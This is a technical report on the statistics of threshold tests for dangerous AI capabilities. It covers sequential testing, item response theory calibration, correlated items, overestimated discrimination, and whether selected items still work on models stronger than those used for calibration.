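*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on early stopping in language model evaluations, gives another reason to be slow to clear a model. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a hard task fails ten attempts in a row 60% of the time, so a rule that stops testing after a run of failures may lead evaluators to conclude that the model can't do the task at all. If the task is dangerous, an attacker who can make many attempts may need only an occasional success.

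The 1% rate applies only to models at or above the top edge of the zone. With a = 3, the same rule clears a model exactly at the cut point 40% of the time. If that is unacceptable, the tester can move the whole zone down until its top edge is at the danger threshold, and choose items for the middle of the new zone. This would cause more false alarms, because the rule would then flag 60% of models half a unit below the threshold.

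### Evidence from human exams

Lin and Spray (2000), in *Effects of Item-Selection Criteria on Classification Testing*, simulated the SPRT with a pool of 360 mathematics items from the ACT, an American college admissions test. They simulated 100,000 examinees whose abilities followed a standard normal distribution. They set the tolerated error rate at 5% in each direction, and a test could continue until it had used every item.

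They compared ranking items by Fisher information at the cut point, by Kullback-Leibler information between the edges of the zone, and by a weighted log-odds ratio, which favours items expected to push the total to a limit fastest. The results were almost identical. At a cut of −0.32 with δ = 0.20, for example, the three rules needed an average of 64.7, 64.7 and 65.7 items. Suen also found little difference between selection methods in tests with several cut points. For pools like these, a tester can simply rank items by Fisher information at the cut point.

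The position of the cut made a much larger difference. The last column of the table shows how often a tester would be right by giving every examinee the more common label without a test. These rates follow from the normal distribution.

| Cut point | Average items (δ = 0.20) | Correct decisions | Correct with no test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.32 | 65 | 94.5% | 63% |
| 0.81 | 17 | 96.9% | 79% |
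| 1.79 | 6 | 99.1% | 96% |

Six items gave 99% accuracy at the highest cut, but this doesn't show that high thresholds generally need few items, because most examinees were far below that cut. Only about 4% were above it, and only about 3% were inside the indifference zone, compared with 15% at the lowest cut. Someone of average ability fails hard items repeatedly, so the SPRT quickly places that person below the cut.

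Frontier models may cluster near the cut, because developers tend to test most carefully when they think a model could be near a threshold, and rival developers often release models of similar ability. If most of the models that matter are close to the cut, tests will be longer than Lin and Spray's averages. The overall error rate will also be higher, because a rule with 5% limits is wrong about 5% of the time at the edges of the zone and up to half the time inside it.

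Lin and Spray also measured how much longer tests become when items are protected from overuse. They drew each item at random from a group of five similarly ranked items instead of always giving the best one. The average test length at the three cuts rose from 65, 17 and 6 items to 101, 29 and 11. AI testers who rotate items so that fewer leak into training data should expect a similar increase.

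### What happens when the test has a maximum length

The SPRT has no maximum length, so real tests need a limit. Testers usually stop after a set number of items and, if the SPRT hasn't reached a decision by then, choose whichever hypothesis fits the answers better. The error rate of these forced decisions can be far higher than the tolerated rates.

Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai (2008) measured the effect in *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing*. They simulated tests of at most 50 items, drawn from a pool of 1,136 real items with a median discrimination of 0.86, and used a zone extending 0.25 on each side of the cut. With tolerated errors of 5%, the capped SPRT failed 16.1% of examinees at the top edge of the zone, who should have passed. In a threshold test, these failures would be missed crossings. With the tolerated rate lowered to 0.1%, the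 actual rate was still 16.5%, and nearly every test ran to 50 items and ended in a forced decision.

They proposed a different rule, the modified Haybittle-Peto test, which replaces the two fixed hypotheses with the ability that best fits the answers so far. After at least five items, the tester declares an examinee below the cut if that ability is below the top edge and fits the answers much better than the top edge does. The tester can also decide early that the examinee is above the cut, using a similar comparison with a lower ability. At the 50th item, the examinee counts as above unless the evidence against the top edge is fairly strong. The researchers used simulation to set the limits so that the error rate at the top edge would be 5% with the 50-item cap.

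The next table translates their results into the terms of a threshold test, with "above the threshold" in place of a pass.

| Rule, with at most 50 items | Missed crossings at top edge | False alarms at bottom edge | Average items at top edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capped SPRT | 16.1% | 16.7% | 44.2 |
| Capped SPRT with a stricter final decision | 5.0% | 39.7% | 44.2 |
| Fixed test of 50 items | 5.0% | 37.1% | 50 |
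| Modified Haybittle-Peto | 5.0% | 40.6% | 24.5 |

The new rule keeps missed crossings at 5% and nearly halves the test length, but false alarms at the bottom edge rise to about 40%. Whatever the stopping rule, fifty items from this pool don't hold enough information to separate abilities half a unit apart with 5% errors in both directions. The new rule does have a safe default, which is to count a model as above the threshold if its results are still unclear at the end.

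Requiring a balance of topics raised the capped SPRT's rate of missed crossings to 19.2%, because the tester could no longer always use the most informative items. The modified rule's rate stayed at 5%, but it needed 29.8 items on average.

Fifty items is a lot for an AI test whose tasks are long and expensive, but steep items considerably reduce the number needed. With a = 3, δ = 0.5 and 5% limits, 97% of tests on a model at either edge would finish within six items. For a model exactly at the cut point, 12.5% of tests would still be undecided after six items, though either decision is acceptable there.

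### Related items count for less

The SPRT relies on local independence. Suppose two items with a = 3 depend on the same trick, so that a model always passes both or fails both. With 5% limits and δ = 0.5, the tester would always stop after these two items. A model at the bottom edge would pass both 18% of the time, so the false-alarm rate would be 18% instead of 4.7%. The risk is greatest in short tests, because a single related pair can determine the result.

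A simple formula covers weaker relationships. Call the difference between a model's result on an item (1 or 0) and its predicted chance of passing the residual. Local independence implies that the residuals of different items are uncorrelated. Now suppose that they have an average correlation of ρ, and that each of n items has information I. The slope of the log-likelihood is a sum of residuals weighted by discrimination. Its variance is nI if the items are independent, but nI(1 + (n − 1)ρ) if they are related. The effective information is (nI)² divided by this variance, or nI/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The n items therefore count as only

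n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, 25 items count as about 11. Adding more items helps less and less, and the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Average correlation (ρ) | 10 items count as | 25 items count as | 100 items count as | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 24.4 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 20.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 11.4 | 17 | 20 |
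| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 10 |

Survey statisticians use the same correction for people sampled in groups, such as households. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to AI tests, in which developers often generate many prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts. Repeated attempts at one task are also correlated, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, treats all attempts at a question as one cluster. Five attempts at each of five hacking tasks give less information than one attempt at each of 25 tasks.

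On large general benchmarks, the average residual correlation between items seems to be small. Li and colleagues fitted a three-parameter model to results from more than 3,000 language models and found averages of 0.002 to 0.011 across five benchmarks of reasoning, science, mathematics and truthfulness. A minority of pairs were much more strongly correlated, with 99th percentiles of 0.14 to 0.26. Li and colleagues attribute these higher correlations to shared templates or topics.

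A 2026 analysis of Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, found an even smaller ρ using 70 models and about 1,000 items. Its best estimate was 0.0008, at which 25 items count as 24.5. Two other methods gave 0.0013 and 0.0019 on the same data, so the upper limit on effective items could be from about 500 to 1,300. Estimates from part of the benchmark were much noisier. Random sets of 200 items gave 0.0015 with a standard deviation of 0.0010, and sets of 50 gave 0.0029 with a standard deviation of 0.0030. A developer with 50 expensive hacking tasks and a few dozen models could hardly measure ρ.

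These averages are reassuring for a test drawn at random from a large, varied benchmark, but less so for a short test of dangerous skills. Items chosen from one narrow field at one difficulty level may well share tools, techniques or background knowledge. If they do, the relevant correlation is closer to Li and colleagues' 99th percentile than to their average. The safest remedy is to use at most one item from each family of related tasks. If that leaves too few items, testers can score each family as a unit. Suen mentions testlet response theory, which extends item response theory to sets of related questions, such as several about one reading passage.

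### Testing one model after another

Developers test many models, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test. If every model is at the bottom edge of the zone, the rule with a = 3 that flags after two net passes and clears after three net failures has a false-alarm rate of 4.9% per model. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is then 40% over ten models and 64% over twenty. For models a full unit below the cut point, the chance of at least one false alarm over twenty tests is only about 5%.

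Even with a low error rate, many flags may be false. Suppose one model in twenty is at the top edge and the rest are at the bottom edge. Among 1,000 models, the rule would correctly flag about 49 and wrongly flag about 47. A flag is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate further than as proof that the model has crossed the threshold.

When testing is repeated, statisticians usually require stronger evidence each time. To keep the total chance of a false alarm near 5% over twenty models, a tester could allow 0.25% per model and still tolerate 1% missed crossings. With a = 3, a decision would then take four net passes or four net failures. The average test would grow to about six items at the edges of the zone and 16 at the cut point, which is practical if the items really are this steep. If the tester can't add those items, lowering the false-alarm rate means accepting more missed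 crossings, which is a poor trade for a safety test.

Missed crossings can accumulate too. If a developer tests ten versions of a model at the top edge, each with a 1.1% chance of being wrongly cleared, the chance that at least one is cleared is about 10%. If the developer then releases whichever version was cleared, its missed-crossing rate will be about ten times what it planned for. To prevent this, it should decide in advance which version's result counts, or treat a flag on any version as a flag on all of them.

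## Can discrimination be estimated from the models that exist?

The short tests described above work only if the items are as steep as the tester believes. Testers can't observe an item's discrimination directly, so they estimate it from the answers of existing models, a step called calibration. They usually estimate difficulty and ability well but discrimination much less well.

### From a table of answers to response curves

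Calibration starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each item, with a 1 for each pass and a 0 for each failure. The standard method is marginal maximum likelihood, and Bock and Aitkin published the usual algorithm for it in 1981.

1. Remove the items that every model passed or every model failed, because they hold no information about differences between models.
2. Guess a discrimination and a difficulty for every item, and assume that the models' abilities follow a standard normal distribution.
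3. For each model, use its answers and the current guesses to work out how likely each possible ability is.
4. For each item, refit the response curve to the passes and failures, counting each model at every ability in proportion to how likely that ability is.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

The algorithm looks for the values of a and b that make the whole table most probable. Write x for a result (1 or 0), P for the chance of passing and φ(θ) for the normal curve. The probability of one model's answers is then

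∫ φ(θ) · ∏ Pˣ(1 − P)¹⁻ˣ dθ

where the product runs over the items, and the probability of the table is the product of these terms over all the models. "Marginal" refers to the integral, which averages over a model's possible abilities instead of fixing one. The last multiplication treats the models as independent of each other.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues followed this procedure in their study of refusal and truthfulness. They collected one answer from each model to each of 5,255 prompts and counted a safe or truthful answer as a pass. They removed unanswered items and items on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067. They then fitted each of the eight benchmarks separately.

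### Items that split the models perfectly

Suppose four models have abilities of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the two weaker ones fail an item of difficulty 0 while the two stronger ones pass it. If a = 1, the 2PL gives these four results a probability of 21%. If a = 3, the probability is 61%, and if a = 10, it is 99%. A steeper curve always fits these results better, so the maximum likelihood estimate of a is infinite. In practice, estimation software stops at a very large number or reports that it failed to converge.

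A perfect split is weak evidence of steepness when few models are near the item's difficulty. For example, if five models have an ability of 0.5, five have an ability of 2, and none is in between, an item with b = 1.25 and a true discrimination of a = 3 has a 37% chance of splitting these ten models perfectly. With a = 2, the chance is still 13%. In either case, a perfect split makes the estimated discrimination infinite if the remaining models are too far away to break the pattern.

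An analyst can prevent infinite estimates by setting a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the data. Multiplying the probability of the data by the prior makes extreme values less likely. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior for discrimination, which rules out negative values and makes very large ones improbable.

For an item that splits the models perfectly, though, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. This can be shown with the same data from the four models, using a log-normal prior centred on 1.65 and taking the estimate at the peak of the posterior on a logarithmic scale. If the prior puts about two thirds of items between 1.0 and 2.7, the estimate is 2.1. If it puts two thirds between 0.6 and 4.5, the estimate is 3.4.

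### How many models it takes

The Fisher information that one model's result gives about an item's discrimination follows from the same derivation as before, except that the slope is taken with respect to a instead of θ. It is

(θ − b)²P(1 − P)

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty gives no information about the item's steepness, a, because its chance of passing is 50% whatever the steepness. A model whose ability is very far from the difficulty gives almost none either, because its result is nearly certain. The most useful models are 2.4/a above or below the item's difficulty, which is 0.8 units for an item with a = 3. To calibrate such items at a cut point of 1.5, a tester therefore needs plenty of models with abilities of roughly 0.7 and 2.3. If abilities are normally distributed, only about 7 models in 100 are above 1.5.

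The next table gives the approximate standard error of the estimated discrimination for an item whose true discrimination is 3. These values hold if the models are independent, their abilities follow a standard normal distribution, and the tester knows these abilities exactly.

| Number of models | Item of difficulty 0 | Item of difficulty 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
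| 200 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

With 200 models, a tester could usually tell an item with a discrimination of 3 at the cut point from one with a discrimination of 1, but not from one with a discrimination of 2.5. With 30 models, even the first comparison would be unreliable. Reducing the standard error to 0.3, a tenth of the first item's true discrimination, would take about 800 models. The real errors are larger, because testers also have to estimate the models' abilities.

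### AI models as a calibration sample

Human exams often have thousands of test takers and far fewer items, whereas AI benchmarks usually have far more items than models tested. In an extreme case, *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimated four properties for each of 41,871 items from the answers of only 12 models. Twelve pass-or-fail results can form at most 4,096 patterns, so most of the items must share a pattern with another item, and the data can't distinguish between items that do.

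Zhou and colleagues checked how stable their estimates were by refitting their neural network to random subsets of the items. The resulting discriminations correlated between .74 and .82 with those from the full set. But the same 12 models supplied the answers each time, so the check doesn't show whether 12 other models would have given similar discriminations.

Running the same model many times doesn't solve the shortage. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated queries may reduce the noise in one model's results but don't create more independent test takers. If a model happens to have learned the trick to one item, it will probably pass that item in most of its attempts, and the extra attempts will provide little evidence of how other models of the same ability would perform.

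Many models are also closely related. Of the 192 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, 36 are Alibaba's Qwen models, including several sizes and updates of the same generation. Related models share training data and methods, so they may pass and fail the same items for reasons other than ability. The earlier formula for related items also applies to related models. If the 192 models formed families of six, with an average correlation of 0.2 between the residuals of models in the same family, they would count as only 96 independent models.

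Bulut's software benchmark has a similar problem. Its 166 runs came from 111 models, counting each undisclosed model and each combination of models as one, and 39 of the runs used the same scaffold. Two other runs had corrupted results. One, by Gemini 3 Pro, was listed as solving 69.6% of the problems, but its file marked every problem as unsolved. Bulut found the error by comparing the files with the reported scores and dropped both runs. With so few strong models, an error like this could noticeably flatten the estimated curves of many hard items.

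### What simulations show

In a simulation, researchers choose the true discriminations, generate answers from them, and see how closely an estimation method recovers what they chose. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, did this for AI benchmarks. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used language model benchmarks, generated answers under three item response models, and covered 18,000 conditions in all. They compared four estimation tools that recent benchmark studies have used:

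- marginal maximum likelihood
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values instead of finding a single best one
- variational inference, a faster approximation to the same idea
- the neural network method of Zhou and colleagues.

The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could handle the size, but they could give unreliable model rankings and item properties when there were few models or when abilities weren't normally distributed. Abilities in real sets of models often aren't normally distributed, and may be skewed or clustered, or have several peaks. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test takers too few to recover item properties well.

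In a simulation of school tests, the errors shrank as the sample grew. Özdemir (2026), in *Estimability before accuracy*, generated answers to 20 items with true discriminations between 1 and 2 and fitted the 2PL 300 times for each sample size. The table gives the root mean square errors for complete data, with the median across fits for difficulty.

| Test takers | Fits that gave usable estimates | Highest estimated a, on average | Error in a | Error in b | Correlation of estimated and true ability |
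| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 43% | 5.77 | 1.29 | 0.64 | .908 |
| 60 | 75% | 5.32 | 1.12 | 0.49 | .911 |
| 80 | 93% | 4.00 | 0.76 | 0.39 | .914 |
| 100 | 97% | 3.45 | 0.61 | 0.35 | .916 |
| 120 | 99% | 3.05 | 0.51 | 0.29 | .919 |
| 200 | over 99% | 2.64 | 0.36 | 0.22 | .920 |

With 40 test takers, the highest discrimination estimate averaged 5.77, although no item had a true discrimination above 2. With 200, it still averaged 2.64. Özdemir also cites an earlier simulation in which a 20-item test needed 500 people to meet that study's standard for item estimates.

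The ability estimates were almost as good with 40 test takers as with 200. Errors in the discrimination estimates for individual items largely average out over a whole test, so a study can rank models well even when its item estimates are poor. Many studies of AI benchmarks check their methods by how well they reproduce rankings or total scores. Those checks can't show whether ten particular items discriminate as sharply as estimated.

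AI testing differs from Özdemir's simulation in ways that make discrimination both easier and harder to estimate. Benchmarks with hundreds of items locate each model's ability more precisely than a 20-item test does, which helps. But the simulated students were independent and had normally distributed abilities, and the simulated items were less steep than the ones a threshold test needs.

Difficulty is easier to estimate than discrimination, and results from real models support this. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated item difficulties from 12 models, then re-estimated them with each model left out in turn. On every benchmark, the new estimates had an average correlation of at least .97 with the originals. This is a lenient check because each new fit used 11 of the same 12 models, but it suggests that no single model determined the estimates.

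### The steepest items in one half of the models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a much stricter check on discrimination. They split their models randomly into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each half separately, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. They then measured how much of that discrimination the same items kept in the other half, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

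| Benchmark | Items | Discrimination kept without priors | Discrimination kept with priors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 520 | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 296 | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, items that looked very steep in one half of the models were only about a third as steep in the other half. Both benchmarks measure refusal rather than dangerous skill. There is little reason to expect more reliable estimates for tests of hacking or virology, because their tasks are expensive and usually have results from far fewer than 192 models.

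Each half had at most 96 models, so estimates from the full set should be more reliable than estimates from either half. The improvement with priors is partly automatic, because a prior pulls the estimates in both halves toward the same typical value. A prior strong enough to make every item equally steep would give 100% but wouldn't help testers choose items. The improvement therefore shows that priors remove absurdly high estimates, but it doesn't by itself show that they identify the steepest items correctly.

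### Selecting lucky estimates

Even if a calibration overestimates discrimination as often as it underestimates it, the errors in the items a tester selects will mostly be overestimates. An item's estimated discrimination can be high because the item really is steep or because the error was large and positive, and choosing the highest estimates favours both kinds of item. Psychometricians call this capitalization on chance. In *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, van der Linden and Glas describe adaptive testing as a case of the general statistical problem of choosing the best subset from a large set of noisy candidates.

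Suppose a pool has 200 items at the cut point, all with a true discrimination of 1.5, and the discrimination estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ten highest estimates will average about 2.5, even though those ten items are no better than the other 190. Because information rises with the square of discrimination, a tester who selects them will overestimate their information by a factor of about 2.8.

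Small errors in estimated discrimination can also lead to a substantial overestimate of how informative the selected items are. *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Veldkamp and Verschoor, 2019) describes a simulated pool of 100 copies of one item with a true discrimination of 1.4. Calibration error alone made the estimates range from 1.29 to 1.52, and the ten copies that seemed most informative had their information overestimated by 20%. The paper also cites a study by Hambleton and Jones in which the overestimate reached 40%.

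A larger pool makes the problem worse because it has more items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, report that in one of van der Linden and Glas's simulations, 20-item tests drawn from a pool of 1,200 sometimes measured ability less accurately than tests drawn from a pool that was smaller relative to test length. In their own simulations, adaptive tests overstated their precision by up to 40% over wide ranges of ability, while tests made of random items didn't. Their smallest calibration sample was 500 people, more than twice the number of models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study. Pool size may also help explain why items from AdvBench kept less of their discrimination than items from HarmBench, which has fewer items.

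Steep items tend to have the least certain discrimination estimates. In a real bank of health questions, *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)* found a correlation of .82 between an item's estimated discrimination and the standard error of that estimate.

### What this does to a threshold decision

Under the earlier rule for items with a = 3 and δ = 0.5, the tester flags a model after two net passes and clears it after two net failures. The error rate at either edge of the indifference zone is 1/(1 + exp(2aδ)), where a is the true discrimination, so a tester who believes a is 3 expects errors of about 5%. The next table shows what happens if the estimated discrimination is 3 but the true discrimination is only the share of that estimate that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in the other half of their models.

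| Share of estimated discrimination that is real | True a | Error rate at the edges | Average items at the edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 3.00 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 76% (HarmBench, with priors) | 2.28 | 9.3% | 3.2 |
| 68% (AdvBench, with priors) | 2.04 | 12% | 3.3 |
| 38% (HarmBench, no priors) | 1.14 | 24% | 3.7 |
| 28% (AdvBench, no priors) | 0.84 | 30% | 3.8 |

In the worst case, the test is wrong about three times in ten. The tester is unlikely to notice, because the test is only about one item longer than expected. A tester who knew that the true discrimination was 0.84 would need seven net passes or failures, and an average of 30 items, to keep errors to 5%.

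Overestimating discrimination also raises the miss rate of the rule that tolerates fewer missed crossings, which flags a model after two net passes and clears it after three net failures. This rule should miss 1.1% of models at the top edge, but it misses 4% if the true discrimination is 68% of the estimate, and 18% if it is 28% of the estimate.

These calculations treat the results from the second half as the truth and assume that every item loses the same share of its discrimination. In reality, some items would keep nearly all of it and others almost none. A test of three or four items would then depend heavily on which ones the tester happened to use.

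### Remedies and their costs

Priors are the easiest remedy, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend them as standard practice for sets of models as small as theirs. With a prior, an item's estimated discrimination becomes roughly a weighted average of its own estimate and the pool's average. Suppose true discriminations in a pool have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and one item has an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 0.6. The weight on the item's own estimate is 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.6²), or 41%, so the best guess of its true discrimination is about 2.1. The drawback is that a prior will understate the discrimination of the few items that really are exceptionally steep, because it lowers their estimates along with those that were high by chance.

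The analyst also has to choose how strong the prior should be, or use a hierarchical prior, which estimates the typical discrimination and its spread from the items themselves. König, Spoden and Frey (2022) studied this method for small samples in *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model* and warn that, without care, it can still pull estimates too far toward the average. The spread is also hard to estimate with only a few dozen items.

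Another remedy is to select items using half of the models and estimate their discrimination from the other half, a form of the cross-validation that van der Linden and Glas proposed. The luck that led to an item's selection doesn't carry over to the second half, so the selection doesn't inflate the new estimates. However, the estimates are noisier, because halving the number of models multiplies each standard error by about 1.4, and the tester also selects items less accurately. Splitting the models by family is better than splitting them at random. If each half contains a Qwen model, the two may pass the same items for a shared reason unrelated to the capability being tested, and the second half will then seem to confirm discrimination that was due to luck.

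Testers can also account for the uncertainty in a and b both when they choose items and when they score answers. Instead of one pair of values per item, they keep many plausible pairs from the calibration. They choose items by their average information across these pairs, and average over the pairs again when they score the answers. Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, compared this Bayesian method with conventional adaptive testing and with two methods that adjust the ability estimates for calibration error. All three methods that account for calibration error reduced the errors in estimated ability, especially when calibration was poor, and the Bayesian method did best. The paper also cites earlier work in which ignoring calibration error shifted ability estimates by 0.3 standard deviations or more at the extremes of the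 scale. A danger threshold is likely to be at the upper extreme, and a shift of 0.3 is more than half of δ in the examples here.

When the tester selects items at a single cut point, averaging can favour poorly calibrated items. An item's peak information is a²/4, and for a given mean of a, the average of a² is higher when a is more uncertain. An item known to have a = 2 has peak information of 1.0, while one whose a has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 has an average of 1.25. Uncertainty in the items' difficulty can cancel this effect.

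Averaging the chances of passing doesn't have this drawback. Suppose an item at the cut point is equally likely to have a = 1 or a = 5. A model at the top edge has a 62% chance of passing if a = 1 and a 92% chance if a = 5, for an average of 77%. A pass then adds 1.23 to the running total in the sequential test, compared with 1.5 for an item known to have a = 3, so the tester needs more answers before deciding. Averaging requires more computation than using fixed estimates, and the averages are only as good as the prior and the independence assumption.

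Veldkamp and Verschoor tried a more pessimistic approach, subtracting a penalty from each item's information, with the largest penalties for the most informative items. The effect on their simulated tests was smaller than they had expected. Penalties may not change the selection much in other pools either. In the bank of health questions, penalising the steepest items by one or two standard errors would hardly have affected their ranking. Lower estimates can still make the tester's error rates more realistic, even if the tester chooses the same items.

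Selecting items by difficulty alone avoids favoring items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. Olea and colleagues describe a study by Willse that found this to be the best alternative to selecting by information, because it gave essentially unbiased estimates of how much information a test had. The tester gives up the benefit of steep items, which can be large if the estimates are good. In the earlier example, ten steep items matched 18 random ones. That benefit would probably be mostly illusory with 30 calibration models, so difficulty alone would be the safer choice. Selecting for discrimination is more attractive with several hundred independent models.

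On multiple-choice questions, the probability a model assigns to the correct answer can give a tester more information than whether the model passed or failed. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding models with such probabilities improved item calibration more than adding the same number with only passes and failures. Many providers don't release these probabilities, though, and there is no simple equivalent for models that reason at length before answering or for hacking tasks that take hours. For the hacking tasks, partial milestones might serve a similar purpose.

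Whichever remedy testers choose, they can check it by simulating from their own fitted model, as Jiang and colleagues advise. They treat the estimated discriminations, difficulties and abilities as true and generate a new table of passes and failures for the same number of AI models. They then calibrate the new table, select items from it, and run the decision rule on simulated AI models just above and just below the cut. They repeat this several hundred times to estimate how often the whole procedure goes wrong, including errors from calibration.

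Bulut followed this advice with 160 simulated leaderboards and recovered the difficulties of software problems well, with a correlation of .96 between true and estimated values. His model gave every item the same discrimination, so the simulation didn't test whether discrimination could be recovered. A threshold test would need a simulation that does. This takes computing time but no new model runs. The results can be too optimistic, because testers who start from inflated discriminations will simulate items that are too steep. They should therefore start from estimates that a prior has already lowered. They should also simulate related models rather than independent ones, with abilities as uneven as those in the real set.

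Testers can guard against overestimating discrimination, using only a few extra items, by designing the decision rule for less discriminating items than the estimates suggest. If a tester estimates a = 3 but plans for a = 2, the rule requires three net passes or failures instead of two. When the true discrimination is 3, the average test at the edges of the zone grows from 2.9 items to 4.6, and errors fall to 1.1%. When it is 2, errors are 4.7%, as planned. But if it is only 0.84, the rule is still wrong 22% of the time, so testers still need a reasonable calibration.

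## Do the items still work for models stronger than any tested?

Calibration describes how items behave within the ability range of the calibration models. The first model to cross a danger threshold may be stronger than all of them, so testers have to assume that the response curves continue upward as the 2PL predicts. Most published tests of selected items can't check this assumption, because their new models are about as strong as the calibration models.

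### New models of familiar strength

In each of 20 random splits, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated the items on 75% of the models, chose items using only those models, and measured how closely a short test reproduced the full benchmark scores of the other 25%. On three of their eight benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items gave 18–34% less error than ten random items. The advantage shrank to 4–21% with 25 items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight.

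Random selection probably catches up because the target was the score on the full benchmark. The error of a random sample keeps shrinking as the sample grows, while any error from a poorly fitting 2PL remains. A threshold test has a different target, so this comparison may understate the value of selection. But splitting the models at random also makes the test easier, since it usually puts close relatives of the tested models in the calibration set. The researchers caution that their short tests don't show that the same items will stay informative for future models.

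Hofmann and colleagues used a stricter calibration, which left out the six models they tested and any related ones. They used each model's estimated ability on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With ten random items scored by percentage correct, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items with the 2PL reduced the error to 14.1 places, and also choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items, the three figures were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so adaptive selection made little difference. The tested models were snapshots of fairly small models during training, and none was a frontier model.

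In Bulut's adaptive test on SWE-bench Verified, 25 chosen problems reached a correlation of .98 with the full benchmark, against .95 for 25 random ones. It isn't clear whether the problem difficulties were set using only other runs, as the method section states, or also using the tested runs, as the limitations section states. Including the tested runs would inflate the result slightly. Even if they were excluded, the runs were split at random, and 143 of the 166 runs shared a model or a scaffold with runs in the calibration set.

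Two earlier projects, tinyBenchmarks (2024) and metabench (2025), used item response theory to cut benchmarks to a few percent of their items while preserving the ranking of models. There is therefore fairly good evidence that short tests work for other models similar to those tested.

### Models stronger than the calibration models

The results differ when the new models are stronger than the calibration models. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) tested this on seven benchmarks from a public leaderboard. For each benchmark, they ranked the models by score, drew 30 calibration models from either the bottom 70% or the bottom 50%, and tested on the top 30%. Each method picked a tenth of the items and used them to predict a model's score on the whole benchmark. The table gives the root mean square error in percentage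 points, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Method | How it picks items | Calibrated on the full range | Calibrated on the bottom 70% | Calibrated on the bottom 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mRMR++ | Items that track the total score without duplicating each other | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Search++ | The best of 10,000 random sets | 2.3 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| Anchor Points | One item from each cluster with similar results | 4.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
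| gp-IRT, from tinyBenchmarks | One item from each cluster with similar fitted parameters | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Random | At random | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| AIPW | At random, with a correction afterwards | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

When the calibration models covered the full range, mRMR++ had little more than half the error of random sampling. When they came from the bottom half, its error was about six times as large, and random sampling beat every method that chose its items. Only AIPW, which also draws its items at random, did better than plain random sampling, but its lead was small and the confidence intervals overlapped.

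mRMR++ also ranked models less accurately when the calibration models came from the bottom half, putting about 24% of pairs in the wrong order, up from 8%. Random sampling got about 12% wrong in both cases.

One reason is that mRMR++ tends to select items of medium difficulty for the calibration models, and much stronger models pass nearly all of these. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using such sets for models significantly better or worse than the calibration models, and note that the method tends to underestimate the best models' scores. The errors fit this explanation. When errors scatter evenly around zero, the average absolute error is usually about 80% of the root mean square error, and this was the ratio when mRMR++ was calibrated on the full range of models. The ratio rose to 93% when it was calibrated on the bottom half, which suggests that most errors were in the same direction.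 They were probably underestimates, which would lead to missed crossings in a threshold test.

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) stayed accurate because it relies much less on the weaker models. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the tester can run only 100.

1. Draw 100 items at random and run the new model on them. Say it passes 60%.
2. Using these 100 items, fit a regression that predicts the new model's result on an item from the 30 calibration models' results on the same item.
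3. Use the regression to predict the new model's results on all 1,000 items. Say the average prediction is 60% for the sampled items and 55% for the other 900, which means that the sample was a little too easy.
4. Correct the score by adding 0.9 × (55 − 60), where 0.9 is the share of the benchmark outside the sample. The estimate is 55.5%.

The regression is fitted to the new model's own results, so the method doesn't assume that a strong model behaves like a weak one. If all the predictions are ten points too low, the difference in step 4 stays the same and the estimate doesn't change.

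Testing models stronger than those in the calibration set increased error much more than testing models from a new family. Bowyer and colleagues also removed one family at a time, such as Qwen or Llama, from the calibration set and then tested on that family. This raised the error of mRMR++ only from 1.90 to 1.92 points, and that of gp-IRT from 2.3 to 2.6.

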